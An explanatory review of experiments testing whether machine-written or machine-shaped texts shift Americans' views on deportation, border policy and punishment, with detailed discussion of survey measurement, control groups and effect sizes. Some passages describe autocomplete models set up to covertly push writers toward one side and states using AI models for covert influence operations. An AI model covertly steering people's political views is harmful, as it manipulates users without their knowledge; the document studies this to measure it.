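# Do AI-generated texts change people's views on immigration and punishment? The evidence and how it is measured

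## The texts, the policy questions and the basic terms

A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to an instruction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Since the early 2020s, political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether text from such systems changes people's views on public policy, including immigration and criminal punishment. Typically, American adults read a short text online (or write one with a model's help, or exchange messages with a chatbot) and then answer survey questions about a policy such as border restrictions, deportation or the death penalty.

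*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of research up to October 2025, defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to shift someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. "Deliberate" matters here because one of the texts below only reports a fact about a man's past and doesn't argue for any policy, but people may still change their answers after reading it.

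People feared political manipulation long before computers. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, point to worries about demagogues in ancient Greece and at the founding of the United States. Language models made it easy to produce political arguments in bulk. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, generated 720 messages on ten issues with 24 models, using three short instructions in which only the issue changed.

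Governments were interested in covert online influence before language models were capable of it. During the 2016 US presidential election, the Russian-backed Internet Research Agency ran thousands of bots that posed as liberal voters and tried to put other liberals off Hillary Clinton, according to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Researchers still dispute how effective such operations are. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has since confirmed that several states used its models to build and run covert influence operations.

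The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 then put chatbots into wide use, which raised a different worry. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes a scenario in which people come to treat AI systems as authorities on politics and elections while someone with bad intentions gains control of those systems.

### Machine-written and machine-shaped text

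Developers first train a language model to continue text by predicting what comes next. The model is still poor at following requests, so they train it further on examples of instructions with good answers. A researcher can then get a political argument with a one-sentence request. One instruction in the 720-message experiment began "Write an argument of around 200 words that would persuade someone to agree", and then gave the position to defend.

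A **machine-written text** is one that a language model wrote in full. A person still chose the topic, the side and the length, so the term describes only where the wording came from, not whose purpose the text serves.

A **machine-shaped text** is one that a person writes with a model's suggestions or rewriting. Autocomplete is the simplest example. In an experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University, participants wrote short essays in a program much like a word processor. Phrases of about 24 words appeared as they typed, and pressing the tab key added a phrase to the essay (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the essay question was "Should the death penalty be illegal?" A participant typed "In my view", and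 the model finished the sentence with the claim that it should be, because the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had set the model up to favour that side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes a forerunner of this experiment, which used an older model, GPT-3, and involved four of the same researchers.

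The autocomplete experiments measured the views of the writer. Text written with AI assistance can also reach other people. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers gave readers paragraphs on political proposals, some written by people alone and some with AI assistance. Writing an argument and reading someone else's are different activities, so effects on writers and effects on readers are separate questions.

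The term machine-shaped also covers text from a model that someone has adjusted to a particular reader or aim. Argyle and colleagues, for instance, produced **tailored messages** by giving the model each participant's answers about age, religion, party and so on before it wrote to that participant. The model still supplied all the wording, so this example is on the border between the two categories, and it is important to state what information the model had about the reader. A **single message** is one fixed text that the participant reads once without replying. In a conversation with a chatbot, each reply depends on what the participant has just typed.

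Some experiments on the same policies use text written without any help from an AI model. The most important kind here is the **vignette**, a short description of a case. Researchers vary its details at random, and participants then judge the case.

### Random assignment, control groups, stance and persuasive effect

In a study with **random assignment**, a computer chooses at random which text each participant receives. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, party and earlier opinions, and also in traits the researchers did not measure. If their answers differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what the researchers gave them. If researchers instead compared people who had already read AI-written arguments for deportation with people who had not, any difference in opinion might have existed beforehand, because people who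 favour deportation may be more likely to read such arguments.

The **control group** is the participants assigned by the same draw to receive no text, or a text or task unrelated to the policy. In the 720-message experiment, the control group went straight to the questions. Chen and colleagues showed theirs a video on a non-political subject. In the experiment with AI-assisted paragraphs, each control participant read one passage on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs or lighthouses. Williams-Ceci and colleagues had their control group write the essay without suggestions.

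A participant's **stance** is how far he or she supports or opposes a stated policy, as given on a survey scale. Researchers often ask about one policy in several ways and combine the answers. The *Supplementary Materials for Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models* list five questions on deportation, each with an answer from 0 to 100:

- whether we should support deportations as a good response to illegal immigration
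- whether they are a bad way to deal with it
- whether they have good consequences
- whether the participant supports or opposes deporting illegal immigrants
- how likely the participant would be to vote for more deportations in a referendum held tomorrow

On the second of these a high number signals opposition, so researchers have to reverse it before they can combine it with the others.

The **persuasive effect** is the average difference in stance between people who received the text and people in the control group, counted in the direction the text argues. In an invented example, the control group averages 50 out of 100 in support of deportation. If readers of a text in favour average 54, the effect is 4 percentage points. If readers of a text against deportation average 46, the effect is also 4 points, because they too moved in the direction the text argued. Because the effect is an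 average, some readers may not have moved or may have moved the other way.

"Percentage point" has two meanings in this literature. In the example it means one hundredth of a scale's full range, but elsewhere it means one person in a hundred. Chen and colleagues, for instance, collected answers on a five-point scale and then also recorded whether each participant supported the policy, which gives the share of people in favour. The two figures can differ. A group's average can rise slightly without anyone switching from opposition to support, but many people can switch with only a small rise in the average if they started close to the dividing line.

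### The policy questions

The table lists the main policies that researchers have asked about. "Harsher" means stricter borders, fewer immigrants, more deportation, heavier punishment or fewer rights for people with convictions; "more lenient" means the reverse. In-state tuition is the lower price that a public college charges residents of its own state. The prison question comes from a vignette used in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018). The vignette came from a telephone survey in 2000, so it was not AI-generated.

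| Policy question | What participants received | Which way it argued | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the US adopt more restrictions at its border? | Machine-written single message | Harsher | Hackenburg and colleagues (2024) |
| Should the number of immigrants the US admits go up or down? (with questions on border spending and visa sponsorship) | Machine-written messages, some of them tailored, or a chatbot conversation | Both: against the participant's starting view | Argyle and colleagues |
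| Should illegal immigrants be eligible for in-state college tuition? | Chatbot conversation | More lenient in two experiments, both ways in a third | *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*; Chen and colleagues |
| Are deportations a good solution to illegal immigration? | Machine-written single messages | Both | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
| Should a man who entered the country illegally go to prison, or what else should happen to him? | Vignette from human researchers | Neither: it states whether he has a criminal record | Egami and colleagues |
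| Should people with felony convictions have the vote? | Machine-written single message | More lenient | Hackenburg and colleagues (2024) |
| The same question | Autocomplete suggestions (machine-shaped text) | One side, which the researchers fixed for each topic | Dolan |
| Should the US ban solitary confinement for juveniles in prison? | Machine-written single message | Harsher: against a ban | Hackenburg and colleagues (2024) |
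| Should the death penalty be illegal? | Autocomplete suggestions (machine-shaped text) | More lenient | Science News |

The wording of these questions is easy to misread. The messages on felon voting argued that the US "should not deny" felons the vote, so agreeing with them is the lenient answer. The messages on solitary confinement argued that it "should not ban" the practice for juveniles, so agreeing with them is the harsh answer. An average across both would measure how much people agreed with the message they read, not whether they had become more punitive.

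Argyle and colleagues meant to give each participant a text arguing against their own position on immigration, but this plan didn't determine which text neutral participants should get. Because of a programming error, they all got one in favour of more immigration.

### Why one question cannot stand in for another

These measures do not form a single scale of toughness, so a change on one does not imply a change on the rest. In the vignette, for example, a "no" to prison can be lenient or quite severe, depending on the person's reasons. After asking whether the man should go to prison, Egami and colleagues asked people to explain their answers and sorted the explanations by theme. Some who rejected prison wanted him to stay in the country and get help, while others wanted him deported instead. Some of the objections to jail were about money. Other people wanted a short time in jail followed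 by deportation.

The tuition question is even less related to deportation. It is about what a college should charge students who are living in the state. Someone can think the lower price is sensible for as long as those students are there and also want the government to deport more people. The arguments differ too, and one about the cost of a degree gives a reader little reason to reconsider deportation.

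Even questions that seem similar can measure partly different things. Argyle and colleagues checked how well their three immigration questions fitted together using factor analysis, a method that estimates what a set of answers has in common. Each question gets a loading, where 1 means its answers follow the common element perfectly and 0 means they don't follow it at all. The loading was 0.91 for the question on the number of immigrants and 0.75 for visa sponsorship, but only 0.5 for government spending on border security. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the common element accounts for, which is about 83 percent for the number of immigrants and 25 percent for border spending. The researchers had reasonable grounds for averaging the three into one score, but we cannot tell from a change in that score which of the three policies people changed their minds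 about, and border spending would be the least safe guess.

The punishment questions cover the political rights of people with convictions (felon voting), the treatment of prisoners (solitary confinement) and the most extreme sentence available (the death penalty). None of them covers how many years someone should serve for a crime such as burglary or crossing the border illegally. That is a separate issue, since a person could want every felon to vote and also want longer sentences.

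The way researchers chose their issues makes it even riskier to apply a result from one issue to another. For the 720-message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues on which earlier work had shown that people's views can change, and on which neither Democrats nor Republicans were already close to one end of the scale. That is a sensible way to compare 24 models, since an issue on which nobody's views changed would show no differences between them. But it means the border, felon-voting and solitary-confinement questions are not a random sample of immigration and criminal justice policy. For the deportation experiment, the researchers looked for highly polarized issues instead.

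A view of a group of people also differs from a view on policy. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had white Americans talk with a chatbot about Latine immigrants. They measured whether participants saw these immigrants as fellow Americans, a separate group or both, and how willing participants were to help them. Someone might come to see immigrants as fellow Americans and still want fewer admitted.

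Few studies have directly tested machine-written text on deportation or prison terms. For deportation, there is at least a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues with 4,955 Americans, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote messages for and against. There is less evidence on prison. The vignette question is about whether the man should go to prison, not for how long, and people wrote its text. Noels and colleagues, in their review of experiments with AI-written policy arguments, name assault weapons, carbon taxes, immigration and education as subjects, but not sentencing.

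## How a change of view is measured

To measure a persuasive effect, researchers must choose when to ask about the policy, how many questions to ask, what scale to offer and what the control group does instead of reading the text. These choices affect how large the effect appears, and a poor choice can make a text look persuasive when it had no effect.

### Asking once or twice

In an **after-only design**, participants answer the policy question once, after the treatment group has read the text, and the researchers compare the groups' averages. Goldstein and colleagues did this in a propaganda experiment that Noels and colleagues describe. Of the people who read a human-written propaganda article, 47 percent agreed with its thesis, compared with about 24 percent of those who read no article. Random assignment meant the researchers didn't need to know what the readers had thought beforehand.

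In a **before-after design**, participants answer the same question before and after reading the text. This gives a more precise estimate of the text's effect than asking only afterward. People's views on deportation span the whole scale, and an after-only study needs a large sample to average out those differences. A first answer lets researchers subtract most of that variation.

A single answer also contains some noise, since people misread questions or click slightly off the point they meant. Averaging several questions reduces this noise. If the slips are independent, the average of three questions has a typical error of 1/√3, or about 58 percent, of the error in one. Real slips are partly shared, so the gain is smaller. In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the score was the average of three questions on whether undocumented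 immigrants should get in-state tuition, government help with college costs, and the same government benefits as citizens.

### One result in different units

Suppose ten people rate their support for deporting illegal immigrants from 0 to 100. Five then read an AI-generated text in favour of deportation, the other five read about coral reefs, and all ten rate their support again. The numbers below are invented, and a real experiment would need hundreds of people.

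| Participant (invented) | Read | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text for deportation | 15 | 24 | +9 |
| B | Text for deportation | 33 | 40 | +7 |
| C | Text for deportation | 45 | 55 | +10 |
| D | Text for deportation | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| E | Text for deportation | 77 | 75 | −2 |
| **Average, A to E** | | **46** | **52** | **+6** |
| F | Coral reefs | 18 | 17 | −1 |
| G | Coral reefs | 27 | 31 | +4 |
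| H | Coral reefs | 44 | 48 | +4 |
| I | Coral reefs | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| J | Coral reefs | 76 | 79 | +3 |
| **Average, F to J** | | **46** | **48** | **+2** |

The readers' average rose by 6 points, from 46 to 52. The control group, which read nothing about deportation, also rose by 2 points, from 46 to 48, so the persuasive effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points. A study that measured views only afterwards would also find a difference of 52 − 48 = 4 points, but only because the two groups happened to start from the same average.

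If everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, two of the five readers supported deportation before reading the text and three did afterwards. The control group had two supporters both times. The share of readers in favour therefore rose by 20 percentage points, entirely because participant C moved from 45 to 55.

To state the effect in standard deviations, we first measure how widely opinions are spread. The control group's final answers lie 31, 17, 0, 17 and 31 points from their average. The squares of these distances add up to 2,500. Dividing by 4 (one less than the number of people) gives 625, whose square root is 25. The effect is therefore 4/25 = 0.16 standard deviations. Some researchers divide by the spread of the *changes* instead, which is much narrower because most people end up near where they began. Here that spread is about 3.7 points for the two groups combined, and the same effect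 becomes 1.07 standard deviations.

The measured effect changes again on a five-point scale. If we divide the 0–100 scale into five equal categories, the readers' average rises from 2.6 to 3.0 and the control group's stays at 2.8. That is an effect of 0.4, or 10 percent of the distance from 1 to 5. Participant C's change, the largest of all, isn't recorded because it falls within the middle category, while D's smaller change counts as a full step.

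| How the invented result is stated | Size |
|---|---|
| Raw change among readers, ignoring the control group | 6 points out of 100 |
| Persuasive effect on the 0–100 scale | 4 points out of 100 |
| Persuasive effect on a five-point scale | 0.4 points, or 10 percent of the range |
| Change in the share who support deportation | 20 people in 100 |
| Persuasive effect in standard deviations of opinion | 0.16 |
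| Persuasive effect in standard deviations of change | 1.07 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and one of 0.8 is large. Results from the same ten people can therefore be reported as either a negligible effect or an enormous one.

Real results show the same thing to a lesser degree. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* tested a chatbot that argued for in-state tuition. The chatbot raised the average across three questions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, or about 9 percent of the range. On the one question that asked about support for in-state tuition, the share of people in favor rose by about 13 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds bigger and leaves out the other two questions.

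### What the control group reads

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) contains a useful warning about control groups. The study analysed answers from 835 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The ten issues included statehood for Puerto Rico and the future of the penny, and none concerned immigration or punishment. On each issue, participants rated their agreement with a claim, read a text for at least 45 seconds and rated their agreement again. One group read texts that GPT-4 had written to persuade them, using details such as their age and politics. The control group read only a sentence restating the claim, such as "The penny should stay in circulation."

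Agreement rose by 0.055 on average after the GPT-4 texts and by 0.056 in the control group, which read the bare sentences. Without the control group, the 0.055 rise would have been mistaken for an effect of the texts.

It isn't clear why a bare sentence moved anyone. People may have had second thoughts on seeing the question again, or the sentence may have shifted their views slightly, since it asserts the position. If it did, the comparison shows only what GPT-4's arguments added to a plain assertion, and a passage on an unrelated topic, such as coral reefs, would have been a cleaner control. A small effect is also still possible, because the spread of the answers implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way on the gap between the two groups. Noels and colleagues list other experiments in which GPT-4 did change political views, so this result doesn't prove that it can't.

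Dalmiere and colleagues got a clearer result from a much smaller model that they trained on persuasive arguments. Its texts moved answers by 0.178, against 0.103 for an earlier version without that training. They report the difference between the two models as d = 0.30, which means 0.30 standard deviations of the changes in people's answers. This is the unit that made the invented effect above look so large, and averaging each person's change over ten issues narrows the spread further. Compared with the neutral sentences, the trained model's effect was 0.122 and the earlier version's was 0.046. We can't convert these figures into percentage points because the paper doesn't give the end points of its scale. The researchers also acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't publicly register their plan before collecting the data.

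Some studies compare machine-written texts with human-written ones. This is a useful benchmark, but it can't replace a control group. In the propaganda experiment, 46 percent of people agreed with the thesis after reading articles that GPT-3 wrote from instructions the researchers had improved, and 47 percent agreed after reading human propaganda. We know that both kinds of article were persuasive only because 24 percent agreed without reading either. Even with a good control group, this comparison measures the effect of the whole text, and finding out which feature caused the effect takes a different kind of experiment.

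### How the first question affects the second answer

Someone who has just answered 30 may feel bound to give a similar answer when asked again, which would hide real persuasion. Political scientists long avoided before-after designs for this reason. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared these designs with ones that ask people only afterwards. Across six studies, the two designs tended to give the same results, but asking twice gave much more precise estimates.

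A larger test did find smaller effects when people had answered beforehand. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) put 13,163 Americans through six experiments on subjects such as foreign aid and affirmative action (again, nothing on immigration or punishment). For each person, two of the six, chosen at random, were after-only. Answering beforehand reduced the effects by about 20 percent on average. In the Prolific sample, for instance, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1 percent of the federal budget raised support for it by 11 points out of 100 in the after-only version and by 7 in the before-after version.

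Jordan and colleagues still recommend, in most cases, asking people both before and after they read a text, because this roughly halved the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). Achieving the same reduction by recruiting more people would take about four times as many, because chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Suppose a text's true effect is 5 points and an after-only study has a standard error of 2. If asking beforehand lowers the average estimate to 4 points and the standard error to 1, the typical error from bias and chance combined is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, compared with 2 for the after-only study. In a very large study with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.25, the after-only design is more accurate, with a typical error of 0.5 points compared with about 1.03 for before-after.

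Putting more questions between the two measurements made almost no difference. Half of the participants whose answer had changed said that their view had stayed about the same. The shrinkage occurred mainly among people who correctly described their own change or lack of change. They may have remembered their first answer and stuck to it, but Jordan and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the experiments themselves affected who gave a correct description. In studies of AI-written texts, a before-after result with a proper control group is therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

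### Demand effects

A **demand effect** is a change in answers that happens because participants guess what the researcher wants. This is a serious concern for persuasion studies because a text in favour of deportation, for example, gives readers a strong hint about which answer the researcher is looking for. Some readers may shift their answers to be helpful. Subtracting the control group's result won't remove that shift if the control group read something unrelated, such as a passage on coral reefs, that didn't give the same hint.

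Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for this by telling some participants what the experiment was about or what the researchers expected to find. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people, and the effects were no different among those who were told. They then offered some participants money for answers that fitted the hypothesis, which changed the results in some cases but not on average. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) describes a similar test with 2,254 people on Prolific, which included an attempt to change attitudes towards a group. Participants believed what they were told about the hypothesis, but it made no detectable difference to their answers.

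The wider psychological literature is less reassuring. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants information about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations. Results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis to one of 0.46 away from it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately pushed participants in 11 standard tasks and estimated limits on the distortion, which averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

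Figures like 0.13 and 0.21 are close in size to a persuasive effect of 0.16. But they come from open, deliberate hints, so ordinary demand effects are probably smaller. There is also evidence against a strong wish to please the researchers. Asking people the same question twice makes a study's purpose more obvious, so such a wish should have made effects larger, but effects were smaller in 16 of the 18 comparisons that Jordan and colleagues made.

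Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, found that even strong experimenter demand couldn't eliminate or reverse a real effect, but that it could produce a false one when they looked for very small differences in large online samples. Demand is a plausible explanation for a shift of one or two points, which some AI persuasion experiments are large enough to detect, but a much weaker explanation for a shift of a third of a standard deviation. The most recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

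### People already at the end of the scale

Someone who answers 95 out of 100 can rise by at most 5 points. If most participants start near the top, a strong text and a weak one will produce similar results. Recoding answers as yes or no limits the measurable change further, because someone who moves from 55 to 90 counts as a supporter both times and doesn't raise the share of supporters.

One check is to look only at people who started out opposed, since they have the most room to move. The second experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* covered in-state tuition, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage, and the effects among initial opponents were similar to those in the whole sample. So the limits of the scale probably hid little there. (Such a check needs opponents in the control group too. People who give an extreme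 answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, whatever they read in between.)

Dalmiere and colleagues found a pattern that looks like a ceiling effect. The trained model's lead over its earlier version was 0.146 among people who began with low agreement, 0.075 among those in the middle and 0.019 among those who already agreed. But these figures deserve little weight, because the same supplementary analysis puts GPT-4 ahead of the neutral sentences by roughly 0.1 or more at all three levels, which is hard to reconcile with the equal averages for those two groups.

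### Follow-ups and dropout

An answer given a minute after reading may be a passing reaction. Noels and colleagues find that nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measure views immediately and that few contact participants again. The exceptions include a study of conspiracy beliefs with follow-ups after about 10 days and two months, and the in-state tuition experiment, in which part of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

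Some participants drop out before the follow-up survey. In the tuition experiment, 3,412 of the original 5,198 completed it, so about a third were missing. Dropout does little harm to the comparison if the same kinds of people leave every group, but a lot if the text itself drives some of them away. For example, two groups might each have 100 people, half of them in favour of deportation. If the text given to one group changes nobody's mind but irritates ten opponents so much that they quit, 50 of the remaining 90 are in favour. That is 56 percent, against 50 percent in the control group, so the text appears to have a 6-point effect. Asking for people's views before the text helps here too, because it shows that those who left were opponents.

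The tuition experiment tested for this kind of uneven dropout. The problem is usually minor in a single short survey. Dalmiere and colleagues excluded 22 of their 857 recruits (under 3 percent) for missing answers.

### Online samples

People on sites such as Prolific answer far more surveys than other survey participants. Jordan and colleagues compared them with participants from Lucid, another commercial source, and from AmeriSpeak, a panel open only to people its organisers select at random. The typical Prolific participant had completed dozens of surveys in the previous month, compared with two for the typical AmeriSpeak member.

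All six experiments nevertheless gave effects in the same direction in all three samples, and the sizes were often close. In the after-only version, describing a policy as "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare" raised support by 20 points out of 100 on AmeriSpeak and by about 17 on both Prolific and Lucid. The largest gap was in an experiment on where to put a clinic for opioid addiction, with effects of 11, 7 and 5 points. An online sample is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a text changes people's views at all, and a rougher guide to how much it would change the public's views. Inattention is a further problem on some sites, because people who skip a text can't be persuaded by it. Lucid participants failed an average of 0.68 out of six quality checks, compared with 0.12 on Prolific.

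### Why ratings of persuasiveness are a poor substitute

Asking people to rate how convincing a text is takes fewer resources than measuring whether it changed their minds. According to *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, OpenAI classified political persuasion as a "medium risk" for its o1 model based mainly on such ratings.

There is some evidence for this shortcut. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, gives a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude afterwards. But this correlation is between individuals, and we usually want to know which of two texts works better. In another invented example, three people read text A, rate it 9, 6 and 3 out of 10, and move by 7, 4 and 1 points. Three others read text B, rate it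 8, 5 and 2, and move by 8, 5 and 2 points. Across the six people, ratings and movement are closely correlated (0.92). Yet text A has the higher average rating (6 against 5) and text B moves people further on average (5 points against 4), so choosing by rating would mean picking the less persuasive text.

Readers' ratings of a text also depend on what they already thought. A supporter of deportation may call a text in favour of it excellent but already agree too strongly to be persuaded further, while an opponent may call it weak and still become slightly less opposed. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people who like a message more don't necessarily change their attitudes, so researchers have to measure attitudes directly.

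*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools seven studies that measured different outcomes, including attitude change, support for policies, compliance with requests and perceived effectiveness. Because the average combines such different outcomes, it doesn't measure how far a text would move someone's stance on deportation or the death penalty.

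## How a text's content is separated from everything else

A persuasive effect belongs to a whole text, and a text has many features at once. Here are two invented passages in favour of deportation:

> **Passage A.** Last spring a man the government had failed to deport broke into a family's home and beat the father. How many more families? Deport them now!

> **Passage B.** Immigration law sets out who may live in this country. When the government does not enforce deportation orders, people who waited abroad for years to enter legally have reason to feel cheated, and others have less reason to wait. Enforcing those orders consistently would make the rules worth following.

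Suppose several thousand people each read one of these passages, chosen at random, and A raises support for deportation by 6 points out of 100 while B raises it by 3. Random assignment makes the two groups of readers alike on average, so A is the more persuasive passage. But the passages differ in several ways. A mentions a violent crime and B doesn't. A also has an angrier tone, has 27 words to B's 49, and tells a story about one family, while B makes an argument about fairness. Any of these differences could explain the gap, or one could add 5 points while another takes away 2.

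Researchers can assign texts at random, but they want to know the effect of something inside the text. Methodologists call this problem **text as treatment**. Researchers can either construct the texts so that little else differs, or adjust for the other differences afterwards.

### The same words from a different speaker

The source is the easiest thing to separate from content, because researchers can keep every word and change only the speaker. *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) did this with real speeches on immigration from before the era of chatbots. Barack Obama's televised address of November 2014 and Donald Trump's of January 2019 both promised tougher border enforcement and protection for some immigrants, so the researchers could take one harsh and one lenient excerpt from each. A voice actor re-recorded all four excerpts.

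In October and November 2020, 13,099 Americans (7,125 Democrats and 5,974 Republicans) took part. The computer assigned each person to one of 11 groups. Eight heard an immigration excerpt, from either the president or the actor. Two heard Obama or Trump give the light-hearted speech in which presidents "pardon" a Thanksgiving turkey, and the control group heard nothing. Everyone then answered 16 questions on immigrants and immigration policy, two of them about deportation. Each answer scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average formed an index, P. The researchers fitted this equation separately for each party and excerpt:

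ln(1 + P) = β₀ + βₘ × (heard the excerpt) + βₘₛ × (heard it from the president) + background characteristics

Here βₘ is the effect of the words in the actor's voice, and βₘₛ is what the president's own voice and name added. (Adding 1 before taking the logarithm keeps people who scored 0 in the analysis.)

Afrouzi and colleagues report their results as relative changes, which are easy to misread. Obama's harsh excerpt lowered Democrats' pro-immigrant score by 7.6 percent from a base of 72.9, or about 5.5 points out of 100. The table shows the effects in points, and a positive number means views moved in the direction the excerpt argued. The margin of error is just under 2 points either way.

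| Excerpt | Listeners | Effect of the words (actor) | Added by the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, harsh | Republicans | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Obama, harsh | Republicans | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Trump, lenient | Republicans | 1.6 | **2.3** |
| Obama, lenient | Republicans | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| Trump, harsh | Democrats | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Obama, harsh | Democrats | 3.0 | **2.4** |
| Trump, lenient | Democrats | 0.6 | −1.1 |
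| Obama, lenient | Democrats | 2.1 | −0.7 |

The words alone changed people's views in seven of the eight cases, though two of those effects are statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level. The speaker clearly mattered only in the two cases in bold, where a party's own leader argued against the party line. The two parties' control groups were about 31 points apart on the index. That gap shrank by about 30 percent when each party's supporters heard their own leader argue against the party line, and the speaker accounted for roughly half of that reduction.

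The researchers explain this with a formula from probability theory. Knowing the source s of a message m makes a conclusion ω more believable when

(1 − P(s | m)) × (P(ω | s, m) − P(ω | not s, m)) > 0

The left-hand factor is surprise, or how unlikely listeners thought this person was to say this. The right-hand factor is reliability, or how much more they trust the conclusion from this source than from others. If either factor is zero, the name adds nothing. The results fit this account, but the researchers didn't measure reliability directly. They knew only that 78 percent of the Republicans were fans of Trump and 89 percent of the Democrats were fans of Obama.

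The turkey speeches tested whether merely hearing a president changes people's answers by reminding them of their party. Neither speech had a detectable effect.

This design assumes that only the source differs between the two recordings. That is mostly true, but the actor's version isn't fully anonymous. The survey introduced it as part of a presidential speech read by an actor, so some presidential authority remained, and some listeners guessed which president it was. In both cases, part of the speaker's influence is counted as an effect of the words.

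The design also can't separate the effects of different parts of the content. Obama's harsh excerpt includes figures, such as an 80 percent rise in deportations of criminals, although Afrouzi and colleagues describe the excerpts as emotional rhetoric without facts and find it notable that such rhetoric moved people. The actor read out the figures, an appeal to fairness and a promise of more border enforcement, and Democrats may have responded to any of them.

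### Many versions of each text

Researchers can isolate the effect of a feature such as crime more reliably by comparing many passages that mention it with many that don't, rather than one of each, because every passage has its own quirks. Suppose these quirks typically shift a passage's effect by 3 points. With one passage of each kind, the difference between them has a typical error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, and recruiting more readers doesn't reduce it. With 25 passages of each kind, the error falls to about 0.8 points.

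Averaging removes only the quirks that vary from passage to passage. If all 25 crime passages are angry, averaging can't separate the effect of crime from the effect of anger. Researchers can deal with this by assembling texts from randomly chosen parts. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer on whether the US government should support protesters in Hong Kong. Fong and Grimmer listed seven themes, among them American commitments to Hong Kong, the protesters' bravery and the threat from China. They wrote about 15 versions of each theme and joined two or three versions at random, which gave 555,660 possible texts. Each participant read one text and rated support for the protesters from 0 to 100. Mentioning American commitments raised support by 5.2 points among 1,983 people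 in December 2019 and by 2.7 points among 2,072 in October 2020.

Themes are combined at random, so bravery appears no more often in texts that mention commitments than the design specifies. The remaining assumption is that the pieces on one theme differ from the rest only in theme. If the writers had made every sentence about commitments more formal, the estimated effect of commitments would include the effect of formality.

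### Turning texts into categories

Often the texts already exist, and nobody built them from interchangeable parts. Researchers then need a rule that says which features each text has. Egami and colleagues call this rule *g*. It works like a codebook, taking in a whole text and returning a short description, such as 1 if the text mentions a crime and 0 if it doesn't. People can apply the rule by hand, or a computer can learn it from examples. If T is the text a person read, the simplest estimate of the feature's effect is

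average stance after texts with g(T) = 1, minus average stance after texts with g(T) = 0

This estimate assumes sufficiency, which means that people respond the same way on average to two texts with the same description under *g*. Formally, E[Y(T)] = E[Y(T′)] whenever g(T) = g(T′), where Y is the stance after reading. Egami and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Two biographies of a political candidate both mention military service, so both are coded 1 under *g*, but one adds that the army discharged the candidate dishonourably. In texts about deportation, a rule that put shoplifting and murder into one "crime" category would cause the same problem. The assumption still allows other features to affect readers, as long as those features are unrelated to the ones *g* records.

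Another difficulty is choosing *g*. Researchers rarely know beforehand which features matter, so they read the texts, look at the results and refine their categories. If they then estimate effects from the same data, they can easily mistake chance for a real effect. Suppose they test 20 features that have no effect, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The risk is greater with text because people can nearly always think of a plausible reason why some group of words might matter.

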